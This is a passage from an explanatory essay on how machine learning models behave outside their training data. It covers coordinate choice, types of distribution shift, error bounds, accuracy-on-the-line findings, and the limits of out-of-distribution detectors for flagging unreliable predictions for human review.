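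The similarities themselves are more informative. Guo and colleagues trained a network on a square wave, a function that jumps back and forth between two values. Two inputs on either side of a jump were close on the number line but far apart by the tangent measure, as they should be, since their correct outputs differ. They also trained a network on the digits 0 to 4 and mapped its tangent features in two dimensions. The trained digits formed separate clusters, while the digits 5 to 9 formed none, even though a 7 looks a lot like a 1.

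In another of their tests, a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on printed ones. It did fairly well on 0 to 5 and on 8, but badly on 6, 7 and 9, and it did better where the printed digits had tangent features similar to those of the handwritten ones. This is encouraging, but the test used only ten printed images of each digit. The study of unseen digits is weaker evidence about errors, because a network trained only on the labels 0 to 4 couldn't have named a 7 however it represented one, and because two-dimensional maps can misplace points.

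### The same task in different coordinates

Balestriero's team and Bonnasse-Gahot reached opposite conclusions largely because they described the data in different coordinates. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice can matter with a simple function. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, they trained a network to predict sin x for values of x between −π and π, and tested it between π and 3π. When the input was x, the average error, as a percentage of the function's typical size, was 0.3% in the training range and 155.9% in the test range. When they trained an identical network on the pair (sin x, cos x) instead, the error was 0.3% in both ranges.

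The sine function repeats every 2π. The value x = 7 is outside the training range, but it has the same sine and cosine (0.66 and 0.75) as 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, which is inside. In the new coordinates, all the data lie on a circle, and the test range covers exactly the same part of it as the training range. So the task is extrapolation along the number line and interpolation around the circle. (The strict hull test would still put new points just outside, as it does on any circle.)

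The example is somewhat contrived, since one of the two coordinates is the answer. The braking data from earlier are a fairer case. The straight line fitted to speed fell about 23 metres short at 130 km/h. A line fitted to the square of the speed, using the same five measurements, predicts 84.5 metres, which is correct to within a few centimetres. This is still extrapolation, because 130² is 16,900 and the largest squared speed in the training data is 6,400.

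Aguilar and colleagues found the same with real planets. They fitted models to 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth-Sun distance, then predicted the orbital periods of 481 planets further out. A network working from the raw distances and stellar masses had an error of 79.0%. A straight-line fit to the logarithms, which is the form of Kepler's third law, had an error of 3.8%. A network given the same logarithms still had an error of 60.9%, so good coordinates are not enough unless the model also extrapolates correctly.

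They also tried tissue images from five hospitals that stain their samples differently. A network trained on images from three of the hospitals ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one 99.8% of the time at those hospitals, and 75.4% of the time at a hospital left out of training. Chance would give 50%. Converting every image to one standard set of stain colours raised the left-out hospital's figure to 98.4%, while an arbitrary recolouring with a similar formula instead lowered it to 63.1%. How unfamiliar the new hospital's images were depended on whether the representation included differences in stain colour.

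### Why the data cannot choose

A developer would like the training data to show which coordinates are right. Often they can't. The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

stays within 0.007 of sin x everywhere between −π and π. At 3π it has climbed to about 796, while the sine is back at zero.

Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well anyone can tell two such functions apart. Suppose that the typical (root-mean-square) difference between them over the training range is ε, and that there are n measurements with random noise of standard deviation σ. For any method of choosing between the two, there is at least one of them that the method will identify correctly, when it is the true one, with a probability of at most

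Φ(√n · ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015. With 100 evenly spread measurements and noise of 0.1, the limit is 53%, hardly better than a coin toss.

With enough accurate measurements, the limit rises towards 100% and no longer matters, but the usual methods may still choose badly. In 300 trials on the sine function, cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data as a test, picked the periodic coordinates 81% of the time and a polynomial otherwise. Testing on a strip just beyond the edge of the training range picked the periodic coordinates every time. A few cases from just past the edge are therefore very useful to a developer who can collect them.

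A good fit within the training range also doesn't show that a network will do well outside it. In a version of the experiment with several variables, the researchers gave a network periodic coordinates whose frequency was wrong by 10%. Compared with a network given the correct frequency, its error was slightly lower in the training range and about 30 times higher outside it. Learned coordinates have the same problem, because training selects them for how well they work on the training data.

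The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a general form of this problem in the 1950s using an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, while the second implies that they will be blue.

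Goodman argued that the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't make the word artificial, because which definitions need a date depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before the date, otherwise green) would have to mention the date to define "green". Whether the next emerald is like the previous ones depends on which words describe it, much as whether the next input is inside the range depends on the coordinates. Goodman preferred words that people had already used in many successful predictions. Scientists similarly take logarithms or square a speed because those choices have worked before. This policy is sensible, but it draws on knowledge from outside the training data.

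### Materials with a missing element

Chemistry offers a large test of whether obvious human categories show when a model is extrapolating. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) set up more than 700 tasks in which the training data left out a whole group of materials, such as all those containing a given element or having a given crystal symmetry. The models had to predict properties of the missing group, mainly formation energy, which is the energy of a compound relative to its separate elements.

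Most of these tasks turned out to be easy, even though leaving out an element sounds like a clear case of going beyond the data. Li and colleagues scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In one database, the Materials Project, a network called ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tasks that left out a single element. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so on 68%. Both failed badly on a few nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

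The successes depend on how the models describe an element. ALIGNN and the tree methods use properties such as electronegativity and position in the periodic table, so they represent a missing element as similar to elements in the training set. A language model that treated each element's name as a separate token did worst on most of these tasks, although it predicted well when no element was missing. A missing crystal symmetry is an even poorer guide to novelty than a missing element. A slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so a training set without any cubic crystals still contains near copies of them.

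To find where the failures came from, Li and colleagues reduced the learned representation of each material to a two-dimensional map and estimated how densely the training data covered the area around each test material. When they left magnesium compounds out of training, the remaining data still covered 76% of them well. When they left out oxygen compounds, 87% of them fell in sparse areas. R² was close to 0 for these, but above 0.9 for some of the oxygen compounds in well-covered areas. More training data did not help with the poorly covered cases and sometimes increased the error. In the largest database, going from 10,000 training structures to a million raised the error on hydrogen compounds about fivefold.

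A laboratory that sent every compound with an unfamiliar element to a chemist would mostly be checking good predictions. The chemist also could not easily have guessed which elements would lead to poor predictions. Oxygen and fluorine attract electrons strongly, but so do sulphur, chlorine and bromine, and ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on each of the last three. The density measure did better than either rule of thumb. Errors were more common in sparse areas, but there were many exceptions, and the measure again relied on a two-dimensional map.

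### What a learned distance gains and loses

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) thinks Chollet and Balestriero and colleagues are probably both right, because most predictions by deep networks are extrapolation by the hull definition but close to interpolation on the manifold. He adds that networks are likely to extrapolate poorly beyond the manifold.

The first part fits the evidence and removes much of the apparent disagreement. The claim about failures beyond the manifold matters more for oversight, but it is easy to make true by definition. Freeborn mentions an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It worked on other even numbers nearby and gave nonsense for odd ones. Marcus took this as a failure outside the training data. On the number line, 7 is inside the data because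 it lies between 6 and 8. In binary, however, every even number ends in 0, so a network that received binary digits would have had no training example with a 1 in the last place. After almost any failure, someone can find coordinates in which the input was unfamiliar, so a boundary is useful only if the coordinates are chosen beforehand.

Distance in the model's own representation meets that requirement. After training, a developer can fix the layer and the distance measure, and a computer can then score each new input before anyone acts on the output. Because accuracy falls gradually with distance, a graded score suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no test. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) defines interpolation as lying inside the hull of a network's learned features. It then notes that a prediction just outside the hull may still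 be trustworthy, and replaces the hull with a softer measure that is also quicker to compute. A learned distance also depends on the model, so the same oxygen compound could be well covered for one network and poorly covered for another.

The drawback is that nobody can draw the boundary without the trained model. A hospital can write "adult chest scans from these two machines" into a contract before the supplier has trained anything, and an inspector can check it without access to the software. Neither can do that with a distance between lists of internal numbers, and the distances change whenever the supplier retrains the model. Somebody also has to set a threshold. The distances studied so far have no natural cutoff, so the choice depends on how many errors people will let through and how much time they have for review.

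An unfamiliar input can look familiar in a model's representation, because training keeps the features that help with the training task and may discard the rest. If a classifier's last layer encodes little besides the spotted pattern, for example, the leopard-print sofa from Chollet's book will land close to the leopards. The same missing features would cause both the small distance and the wrong label.

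### New to the system or new to its developer

Chollet has also proposed judging novelty by what the developer knew. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines system-centric generalisation as handling situations the system has not encountered, and developer-aware generalisation as handling situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Developers build their own knowledge into a system, so comparing new cases only with the training data can credit the system with the developer's foresight.

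The experimenter who squared the speeds is an example. A stop at 130 km/h was new to the model, but the experimenter knew the physics of braking and had already accounted for it. By the developer-aware standard, the model's success at 130 km/h shows hardly any generalisation, and the same is true of the success of the network that received (sin x, cos x).

Chollet's scale runs from local to broad to extreme generalisation. Broad generalisation means handling a whole category of tasks without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. His example is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Extreme generalisation extends this to entirely new kinds of task, and in 2019 Chollet saw it only in humans and perhaps some other living things.

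This idea of novelty is attractive for oversight because if nobody has thought about a situation, no design decision covers it. That is a reason to involve a person, whatever the model's distance score. The idea also supports writing an operational design domain, since the developer can list the conditions people considered and treat everything else as unforeseen.

But a model can fail even under conditions its developer foresaw. A materials scientist may expect oxygen compounds to turn up and still have a model that fails on them. A list of foreseen conditions also depends on how detailed its descriptions are. "Dry roads in daylight" includes a dry road with a mattress lying on it, and a developer who never thought of mattresses won't have excluded that case. Deciding which details to include is the same problem as choosing coordinates, except that the description is in words.

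## How accuracy changes when the data shift

The definitions of range discussed so far compare a new input with the training inputs but don't take the correct answers into account. A hospital about to install a model could instead ask how its patients and their diagnoses differ from those in the training data. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. Only some kinds of shift make inputs look unfamiliar.

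### Older patients, rarer diseases, new definitions

Here x is an input, such as a chest X-ray, and y is its label, such as "pneumonia". P(x) is how common an input is, P(y) is how common a label is, and P(y|x) is how likely a label is for a given input.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, a hospital might use a model trained mostly on X-rays of adults under 60 to read X-rays of people in their eighties. A given X-ray still has the same correct diagnosis, but X-rays that were rare in training are now common. People usually mean this kind of shift when they talk about a model leaving its training data.

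In label shift, how common each label is, P(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each label stay the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of X-rays that show pneumonia and 10% of those that don't. In an emergency department where one patient in five has pneumonia, the model makes 180 correct flags and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69% of its flags are right. If the hospital then uses it to screen 1,000 people, ten of whom have pneumonia, it makes 9 correct flags and 99 false ones, so only 8% are right. Every X-ray resembles ones from the training data, and the model's overall accuracy is 90% in both places. Anyone who knows how common pneumonia is in the new group can easily adjust for the shift.

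The relation between input and label can also change, so that the same input has a new right answer. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, so a reading of 135/85 now counts as high. A model trained on older records would misclassify that reading, even though its training data include thousands like it. No measure of distance from the training inputs could detect this error, because the inputs are the same as before.

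Researchers sometimes create this kind of shift deliberately. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose colour is correlated with the label. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) discusses three versions of it. The colour agrees with the label for about 90% of images in the first version, 80% in the second and 10% in the third, so a model that used only colour would be right at those same rates. Standard training methods did well on the first two versions and badly on the third. Yet the third contains no new kind of image, since a minority of digits in the other two already had the "wrong" colour. The link between colour and label is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

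### A limit on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the old setting the source (S) and the new one the target (T). For a model h that gives yes-or-no answers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_T(h) is the error rate of the model h in the new setting, and ε_S(h) is its error rate in the old setting, which an ordinary test estimates. The other two terms depend on the class of models that h comes from, such as all straight-line classifiers.

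The divergence d(S, T) measures how different the two sets of inputs look to that class. Take any two models in the class and find how often they disagree with each other in each setting. Half of d is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. Computing it requires inputs from both settings but no labels. In practice, a developer can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better that classifier does, the larger the divergence. (With limited samples, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

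The last term, λ, is the lowest total error across the two settings that any model in the class achieves. The model that achieves it is called the best joint hypothesis. If λ is large, no model in the class does well in both settings, so we cannot expect training on the old data to produce one that does well in the new setting.

The proof compares h with this best joint model. In the new setting, h can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher in the new setting than in the old one. In the old setting, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

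The blood pressure example shows why λ matters. Suppose a model has learned the old threshold perfectly, and 15% of patients have readings that count as high only under the new one. The model's error under the old threshold is zero, and the divergence is also zero because the patients are the same. Any rule must misclassify those 15% under one threshold or the other, so λ is 0.15. The bound therefore allows an error of up to 15%, which is the error the model makes under the new threshold.

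Nobody can calculate λ without labels from the new setting, because part of it is an error rate in that setting. Analysing the inputs more closely wouldn't help, because the clinic would have recorded the same readings if the specialists had left the threshold alone, and λ would then have been zero. Ben-David and colleagues expected the labelling rule to change little in practice. One of their examples was a spam filter that moves from one user to another, and people mostly agree about what counts as spam. The assumption is less safe in medicine, where definitions and treatments change.

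The bound can also be far too pessimistic. Suppose two hospitals print different marks in the corners of their X-rays. A flexible class of models will include two that agree on every X-ray with the first mark and disagree on every X-ray with the second. Half of d is then 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%, even if the model in use ignores the marks.

### Straight lines and constants

The bound limits a model's error but doesn't determine what a network will output far from its data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied these outputs for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, so its output must eventually follow a straight line as the input moves in any one direction. Xu and colleagues found that this happens almost as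 soon as the input leaves the training range. They proved how quickly the outputs approach a line for an idealised two-layer network, infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps, and saw the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

For the braking data, suppose a ReLU network learned the true curve perfectly between 40 and 80 km/h, then continued in a straight line at the curve's slope at 80 km/h. At 130 km/h it would predict 72 metres, but the true distance is 84.5 metres. This error is smaller than that of the straight line fitted to all five stops, but still dangerous for a car.

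Xu and colleagues found that such networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did extrapolate linear functions, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. When some directions were missing, the networks could get even a linear function wrong. The paper connects this to spurious correlations. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, the training data lack some combinations of animal and background. Changing the networks' units helped when the new units matched the task. Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking squares gives higher powers. As with squaring the speed, someone had to build in the right form beforehand.

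In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as image or text inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best single output the network could give if it ignored its input. For a classifier, that output is the frequency of each label in the training data, so with ten equally common labels, the predicted probabilities drift towards 10% each.

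They tested eight datasets with shifts such as added noise and a change from photographs to sketches. They measured each shift by training a small classifier to tell the training data from the new data, which gives a score from 0.5 (indistinguishable) to 1 (always distinguishable). Outputs generally moved closer to the constant as this score rose. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs match the network's learned weights poorly. Each layer multiplies its input by these weights and adds fixed numbers called biases, so a poor match shrinks the signal from layer to layer until the biases dominate. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* that networks also learn this constant early in training, before they use the input.

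Kang's results are compatible with Xu's straight lines, because Xu's theorem covers inputs whose numbers grow without limit, whereas Kang's team mostly used images with unfamiliar content but pixel values of ordinary size.

This drift is useful if the constant is a cautious answer. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict the score for each possible response, which was +1 for naming the right category, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten categories, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for naming any category and 0 for abstaining, so a network that drifts towards it will abstain. These networks abstained more often as photographs became noisier, while an ordinary classifier, which wasn't trained with the option to abstain, almost never did. But the drift didn't occur for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to fool the model, and Kang and colleagues do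 not yet know how to predict when it will occur.

A constant answer may also be right or wrong by luck. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables so they can make predictions about a new one without further training. It shows that far from the data, such a model's accuracy approaches the share of new cases for which its constant answer is correct. In a forestry dataset, trees at unfamiliar elevations were mostly subalpine species, which the constant answer matched poorly. In an income dataset, always answering "low income" was more accurate for women than the model's usual predictions, because fewer of the women had high incomes. So a model can become more accurate by luck as it moves away from its training data.

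### Accuracy on the line

Ben-David's bound allows accuracy in a new setting to vary widely. In practice, accuracy is often much more regular, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each on new cases from its training distribution and on cases from a shifted one. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes, the models often fell close to a straight line. In this table, an R² of 1 would mean every model was exactly on the line.

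| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A new test set collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A new test set collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | Cameras at other locations | 66 | 0.881 |

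Accuracy was typically lower on the shifted data, as the second premise predicts. It dropped even on careful copies of the original test sets, although people do about equally well on the old and new images. But models that did better on familiar data also did better on shifted data, and by a predictable amount. If this held everywhere, a hospital could choose the model with the best ordinary test score and expect it to be the best after a shift too.

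To predict the actual score, the hospital would need to know where the line is, and plotting it requires labels from the new setting. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree tends to follow a similar one. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so the hospital could use the agreement line to estimate the accuracy line.

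Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most worrying involved slides of breast cancer tissue from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on familiar slides scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from the new hospital. Testing only on familiar slides would not have revealed these differences. Random noise added to the CIFAR-10 photographs also broke the pattern, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93. Different kinds of noise can therefore have very different effects.

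Later work has confirmed the trend in many settings. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers on gradually increasing changes, still found that accuracy on familiar images correlated with accuracy on changed ones. Larger models lost less accuracy, but this was explained by their better performance on familiar images. The trend is also common enough among language models that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) subtracts its effect before comparing their results on different shifted tests.

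### Averages that hide failing patients

Accuracy on the line describes averages, and recent work has shown that averages can conceal a great deal. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to distinguish chest X-rays with an abnormal finding from those without. The training X-rays came from four datasets, and the 71,433 X-rays in the shifted test set came from a fifth. Across models, accuracy on familiar X-rays and on the new ones had a correlation of 0.86.

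They then searched for the subset of new X-rays where this correlation was lowest. In a subset of 55,000, or 77% of the total, it was −0.60, meaning that models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. Patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, were more common in the subset than in the full test set.

A search for a negative correlation will usually find one, so the researchers checked the result on models that the search had not used. The negative correlation remained, even when the new models had a different architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the X-rays that models most often got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so the selected subset isn't just a collection of hard cases. The size of such subsets varied a lot between datasets. In one that tests object recognition across artistic styles, the subset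 made up no more than 8% of the images. A negative correlation also doesn't imply low accuracy. On the tumour slides, every model still did better than chance on the selected images.

Salaudeen and colleagues also tested whether distance could find these failures. They selected the images farthest from the training data in the learned representation of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. The correlation usually stayed positive for these images, so distance missed the failures that the search had found. Distance in a learned representation was the best available sign of error in the previous section, but it doesn't reveal whether a spurious correlation has stopped working. The search can't reveal this in advance either, because it needs the correct labels.

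Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that many earlier benchmarks showed a reassuring line because most of them don't include a shift that makes a spurious correlation harmful. If photographs of cows come from farms in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by recognising grass. The authors recommend looking for real events that disrupt such correlations, such as a pandemic. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that errors in the training labels, combined with irrelevant features, can also be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data negative.

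Estimating accuracy without labels also fails in these cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data. The methods failed when the shift involved groups defined by a strong spurious correlation, so they are least dependable for the failures that are hardest to see. They worked when the benchmark split images by category, without such a correlation.

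Spurious correlations can reduce accuracy on a group even when the data don't shift. The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most land birds on land. Waterbirds on land are rare but present in the training data. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports that a standard model is right only 57.3% of the time on its worst group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports that accuracy on a smile-recognition task averaged 59.4% across groups but was 1.0% in the worst one.

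Both papers also show that developers can recover much of the lost accuracy. Kumar altered each training image slightly and checked whether the trained model changed its answer. The answer rarely changed for images that follow the shortcut, but it changed far more often for exceptions. Giving the exceptions more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% achieved with human-supplied group labels. In the smile task, the best of five correction methods raised the worst group's accuracy to 84.4%. Using a larger model may not replace these corrections. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares overall accuracy with worst-group accuracy on faces and cars and concludes that increasing model size does not reduce bias enough on its own.

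### Does CLIP just have more familiar data?

CLIP, released in 2021, did far better than earlier models on sketches, paintings and other shifted versions of ImageNet. An obvious explanation is that CLIP had trained on so many images from the web that the tests were no longer new to it. If so, its success would be interpolation and would not count against the second premise.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training data contain near copies of the test images. It removed every web image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's training images are, then trained CLIP models on the rest. These models lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than ImageNet models with matched performance, so near copies cannot explain most of CLIP's advantage.

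The experiment shows that closeness to individual training images is a poor guide to how well a model will do, at least when those images are very varied. It doesn't settle whether CLIP can handle a style it has never seen, because some sketches may have stayed in the training set. For example, a sketch of a teapot would stay if it were less similar to a test sketch of a dog than an ImageNet photograph of a dog is. The remaining images could still teach a model what sketches are like in general.

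### What remains of the second premise

Under covariate shift, models often do worse on average outside their training data, consistent with the second premise. But the drop ranges from almost nothing to a fall from 95% accuracy to chance, and models had little trouble with many of the materials tasks that left a whole element out of training. The evidence is weaker for the other half of the premise, that familiar inputs are safe. The correct answer for the same blood pressure reading can change, and a model can fail on patients who don't look unusual by any measure of distance.

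A hospital that sends only unfamiliar cases to its doctors would therefore miss a change in the relation between input and label. To detect such a change, the hospital needs new labels from its own patients. The simplest way to get them is to have doctors diagnose a random sample of cases, including ones that look routine, without seeing the model's answer.

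## Detecting unreliable inputs before acting on them

A hospital could learn from fresh diagnoses of a random sample that its model had begun to fail, but only after the first wrong answers. The third premise requires a warning before anyone uses the output. For about a decade, researchers have worked on software to provide such warnings, mostly under the name out-of-distribution detection. An out-of-distribution input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. Every detector has to test indirectly whether an input does.

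### Scores and thresholds

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number for each label, z₁, …, z_K, and the softmax formula turns these into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The detector flags the input if the highest probability is low.

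Another score is an input's distance from the training data in the learned representation, which is a fair predictor of error, as discussed in earlier sections. A popular version, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the input's coordinates in that representation are from the centre of the nearest category, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Developers can also train a separate model to estimate how common each kind of input is (its density) and flag the rare ones. Or they can train several models on the same data and flag the inputs for which the models give different answers.

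Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar cases pass. The model abstains from answering flagged cases, which go to a person or another system.

### What 1,500 reviews achieve

Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 500 wrong. A detector flags the 1,500 most unusual scans, which contain 300 of the errors, and radiologists correct those. The table compares this with some alternatives.

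| Scans reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left | Error rate among unreviewed scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 at random | 75 | 425 in 8,500 | 5.0% |
| The 1,500 most unusual | 300 | 200 in 8,500 | 2.4% |
| The 3,000 most unusual | 380 | 120 in 7,000 | 1.7% |
| The 1,500 most unusual, once errors no longer look unusual | 75 | 425 in 8,500 | 5.0% |

The detector halves the error rate, but the radiologists also review 1,200 scans that the model had read correctly. In this example, reviewing another 1,500 scans catches only 80 more errors, because the radiologists reviewed the most suspicious scans first.

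In the last row, the model makes just as many mistakes, but they are spread evenly over ordinary and unusual scans. The detector still flags 1,500 scans, so the radiologists are as busy as before, but they catch no more mistakes than random checks would. They could notice this if they keep records, because they would be correcting one flagged scan in 20 instead of one in five.

Even those records would not reveal a new kind of error added to the existing ones. If the model also begins to misread 400 ordinary-looking scans, radiologists still correct one flagged scan in five, but the error rate among unreviewed scans rises to 7.1%.

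### Novelty and error

The example works only if errors are more common among unusual inputs. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers should test directly whether a detector catches wrong answers, rather than treat novelty as a stand-in for error. Classifiers of small photographs provide an example of each combination of novelty and error.

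| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photograph of a truck, labelled "truck" | One of the 127 photographs, out of 50,000 in its own training set, that a network still mislabelled |
| **Novel input** | A photograph of a cat at four times its normal brightness, still labelled "cat" | A frog shown to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs |

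A perfect novelty detector would send the bright cat to a reviewer for no reason and let the mislabelled training photographs through.

It is also unclear where novelty starts. The network was 93.7% accurate on the original photographs, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. No brightness marks the edge of the training distribution, but anyone with the correct labels can count the errors. In *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) want models to report every extrapolation, but they concede that no "magic criterion" shows when extrapolation is undesirable.

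Guérin's team simulated a perfect novelty detector by telling it which test images were novel. They tested it on 27 collections of images, with two networks each. When the novel images belonged to new categories, the detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most tests. It did worse when the novel images were altered versions of familiar ones.

These figures depend heavily on the proportion of novel images. Suppose a model misreads 5% of familiar images and every novel one. With 10,000 of each, a perfect novelty detector misses 500 of the 10,500 errors, or about 5%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 novel ones, it misses 500 of 600, or 83%. Novel cases are presumably a minority in most real uses, so benchmarks with many novel images probably make novelty detection look more useful than it is.

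### Dogs among the cats

Real detectors are far from perfect even at finding novelty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this is because the detectors measure the wrong things. A classifier's outputs show whether its label is uncertain, and its internal coordinates show whether the input has unusual features, but neither establishes that the input came from a different distribution.

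In one test, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown photographs of dogs. Its learned representations of the dogs were mixed in with those of the cats, the same problem as with the leopard-print sofa. The Mahalanobis distance ranked a random dog as more unusual than a random familiar image only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Confidence was also a poor way to detect novel photographs. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs also accepted, on average, more than 60% of novel ones. Detection improved only slowly as models got larger. Even the features of a very large model, pretrained on images from across the internet, could not separate some novel photographs from familiar ones.

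Some of what Li and colleagues count as failure matters less for human review. Networks had low confidence on familiar photographs that contained several objects, where more than one label could be correct. Flagging these photographs is a mistake if the aim is to detect novelty, but a reviewer might well want to see them. Confidently mislabeling a novel photograph is a failure for both purposes.

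Density has a different weakness, because even a perfect model of the familiar data can misjudge which inputs are more likely to be novel. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and novel ones come from the same curve centred on 2. Density ranks −2 as more suspicious than 1, although 1 is much more likely to be novel. It ranks a random novel number as more suspicious than a random familiar one about 86% of the time. Ranking larger numbers as more suspicious raises this to 92%, but requires knowing that novel numbers tend to be larger. Density also changes with the coordinates used to describe the data, so the problem of choosing coordinates remains.

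Developers can train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but the examples may not resemble what arrives later. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards, porcupines and "other", with cups and skyscrapers as the examples of "other". It put bottles and cans under "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another test, training a network to be uncertain about images from outside its categories made it better at detecting most new categories, but its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which it should have been able to label.

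A more targeted check is whether the features a model normally relies on are present in its internal representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* describes a 2026 proposal to discard predictions when those features are absent. This could catch an unreliable input even when the image looks valid and the model's output is confident, but it would miss errors that occur with all the usual features present.

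### Confidence that grows with distance

Confidence can even rise as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for ReLU networks whose outputs follow straight lines far from the data. When all the numbers in almost any input are multiplied by a growing factor, the network's raw score for each label eventually changes at a constant rate. Unless two labels share exactly the same rate, the gap between the highest score and the others grows without limit, and that label's softmax probability approaches 100%.

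For example, if the raw numbers for two labels are 2α and α, the model's confidence in the leading label rises from 73% at α = 1 to 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10, even though the input has become no clearer. A rule that abstains when confidence is low would let these inputs through. Dividing all the raw numbers by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but confidence would still approach 100% as α grows, only more slowly.

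Like Xu's theorem, this one requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It matters more for tables of measurements. If a clerk enters a patient's weight in grams instead of kilograms, such a network may return a diagnosis with near-total confidence. Checking the entry against the range of weights in the training data would detect the error better than relying on the model's confidence.

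How confident a network is far from its training data depends on its design. Hein and colleagues also prove that networks whose outputs depend on distance to stored training points give nearly equal probabilities to every label when the input is far from all of those points. For ordinary networks, they added random noise images to the training data and penalised confident answers on those images. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on several unrelated image collections, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar.

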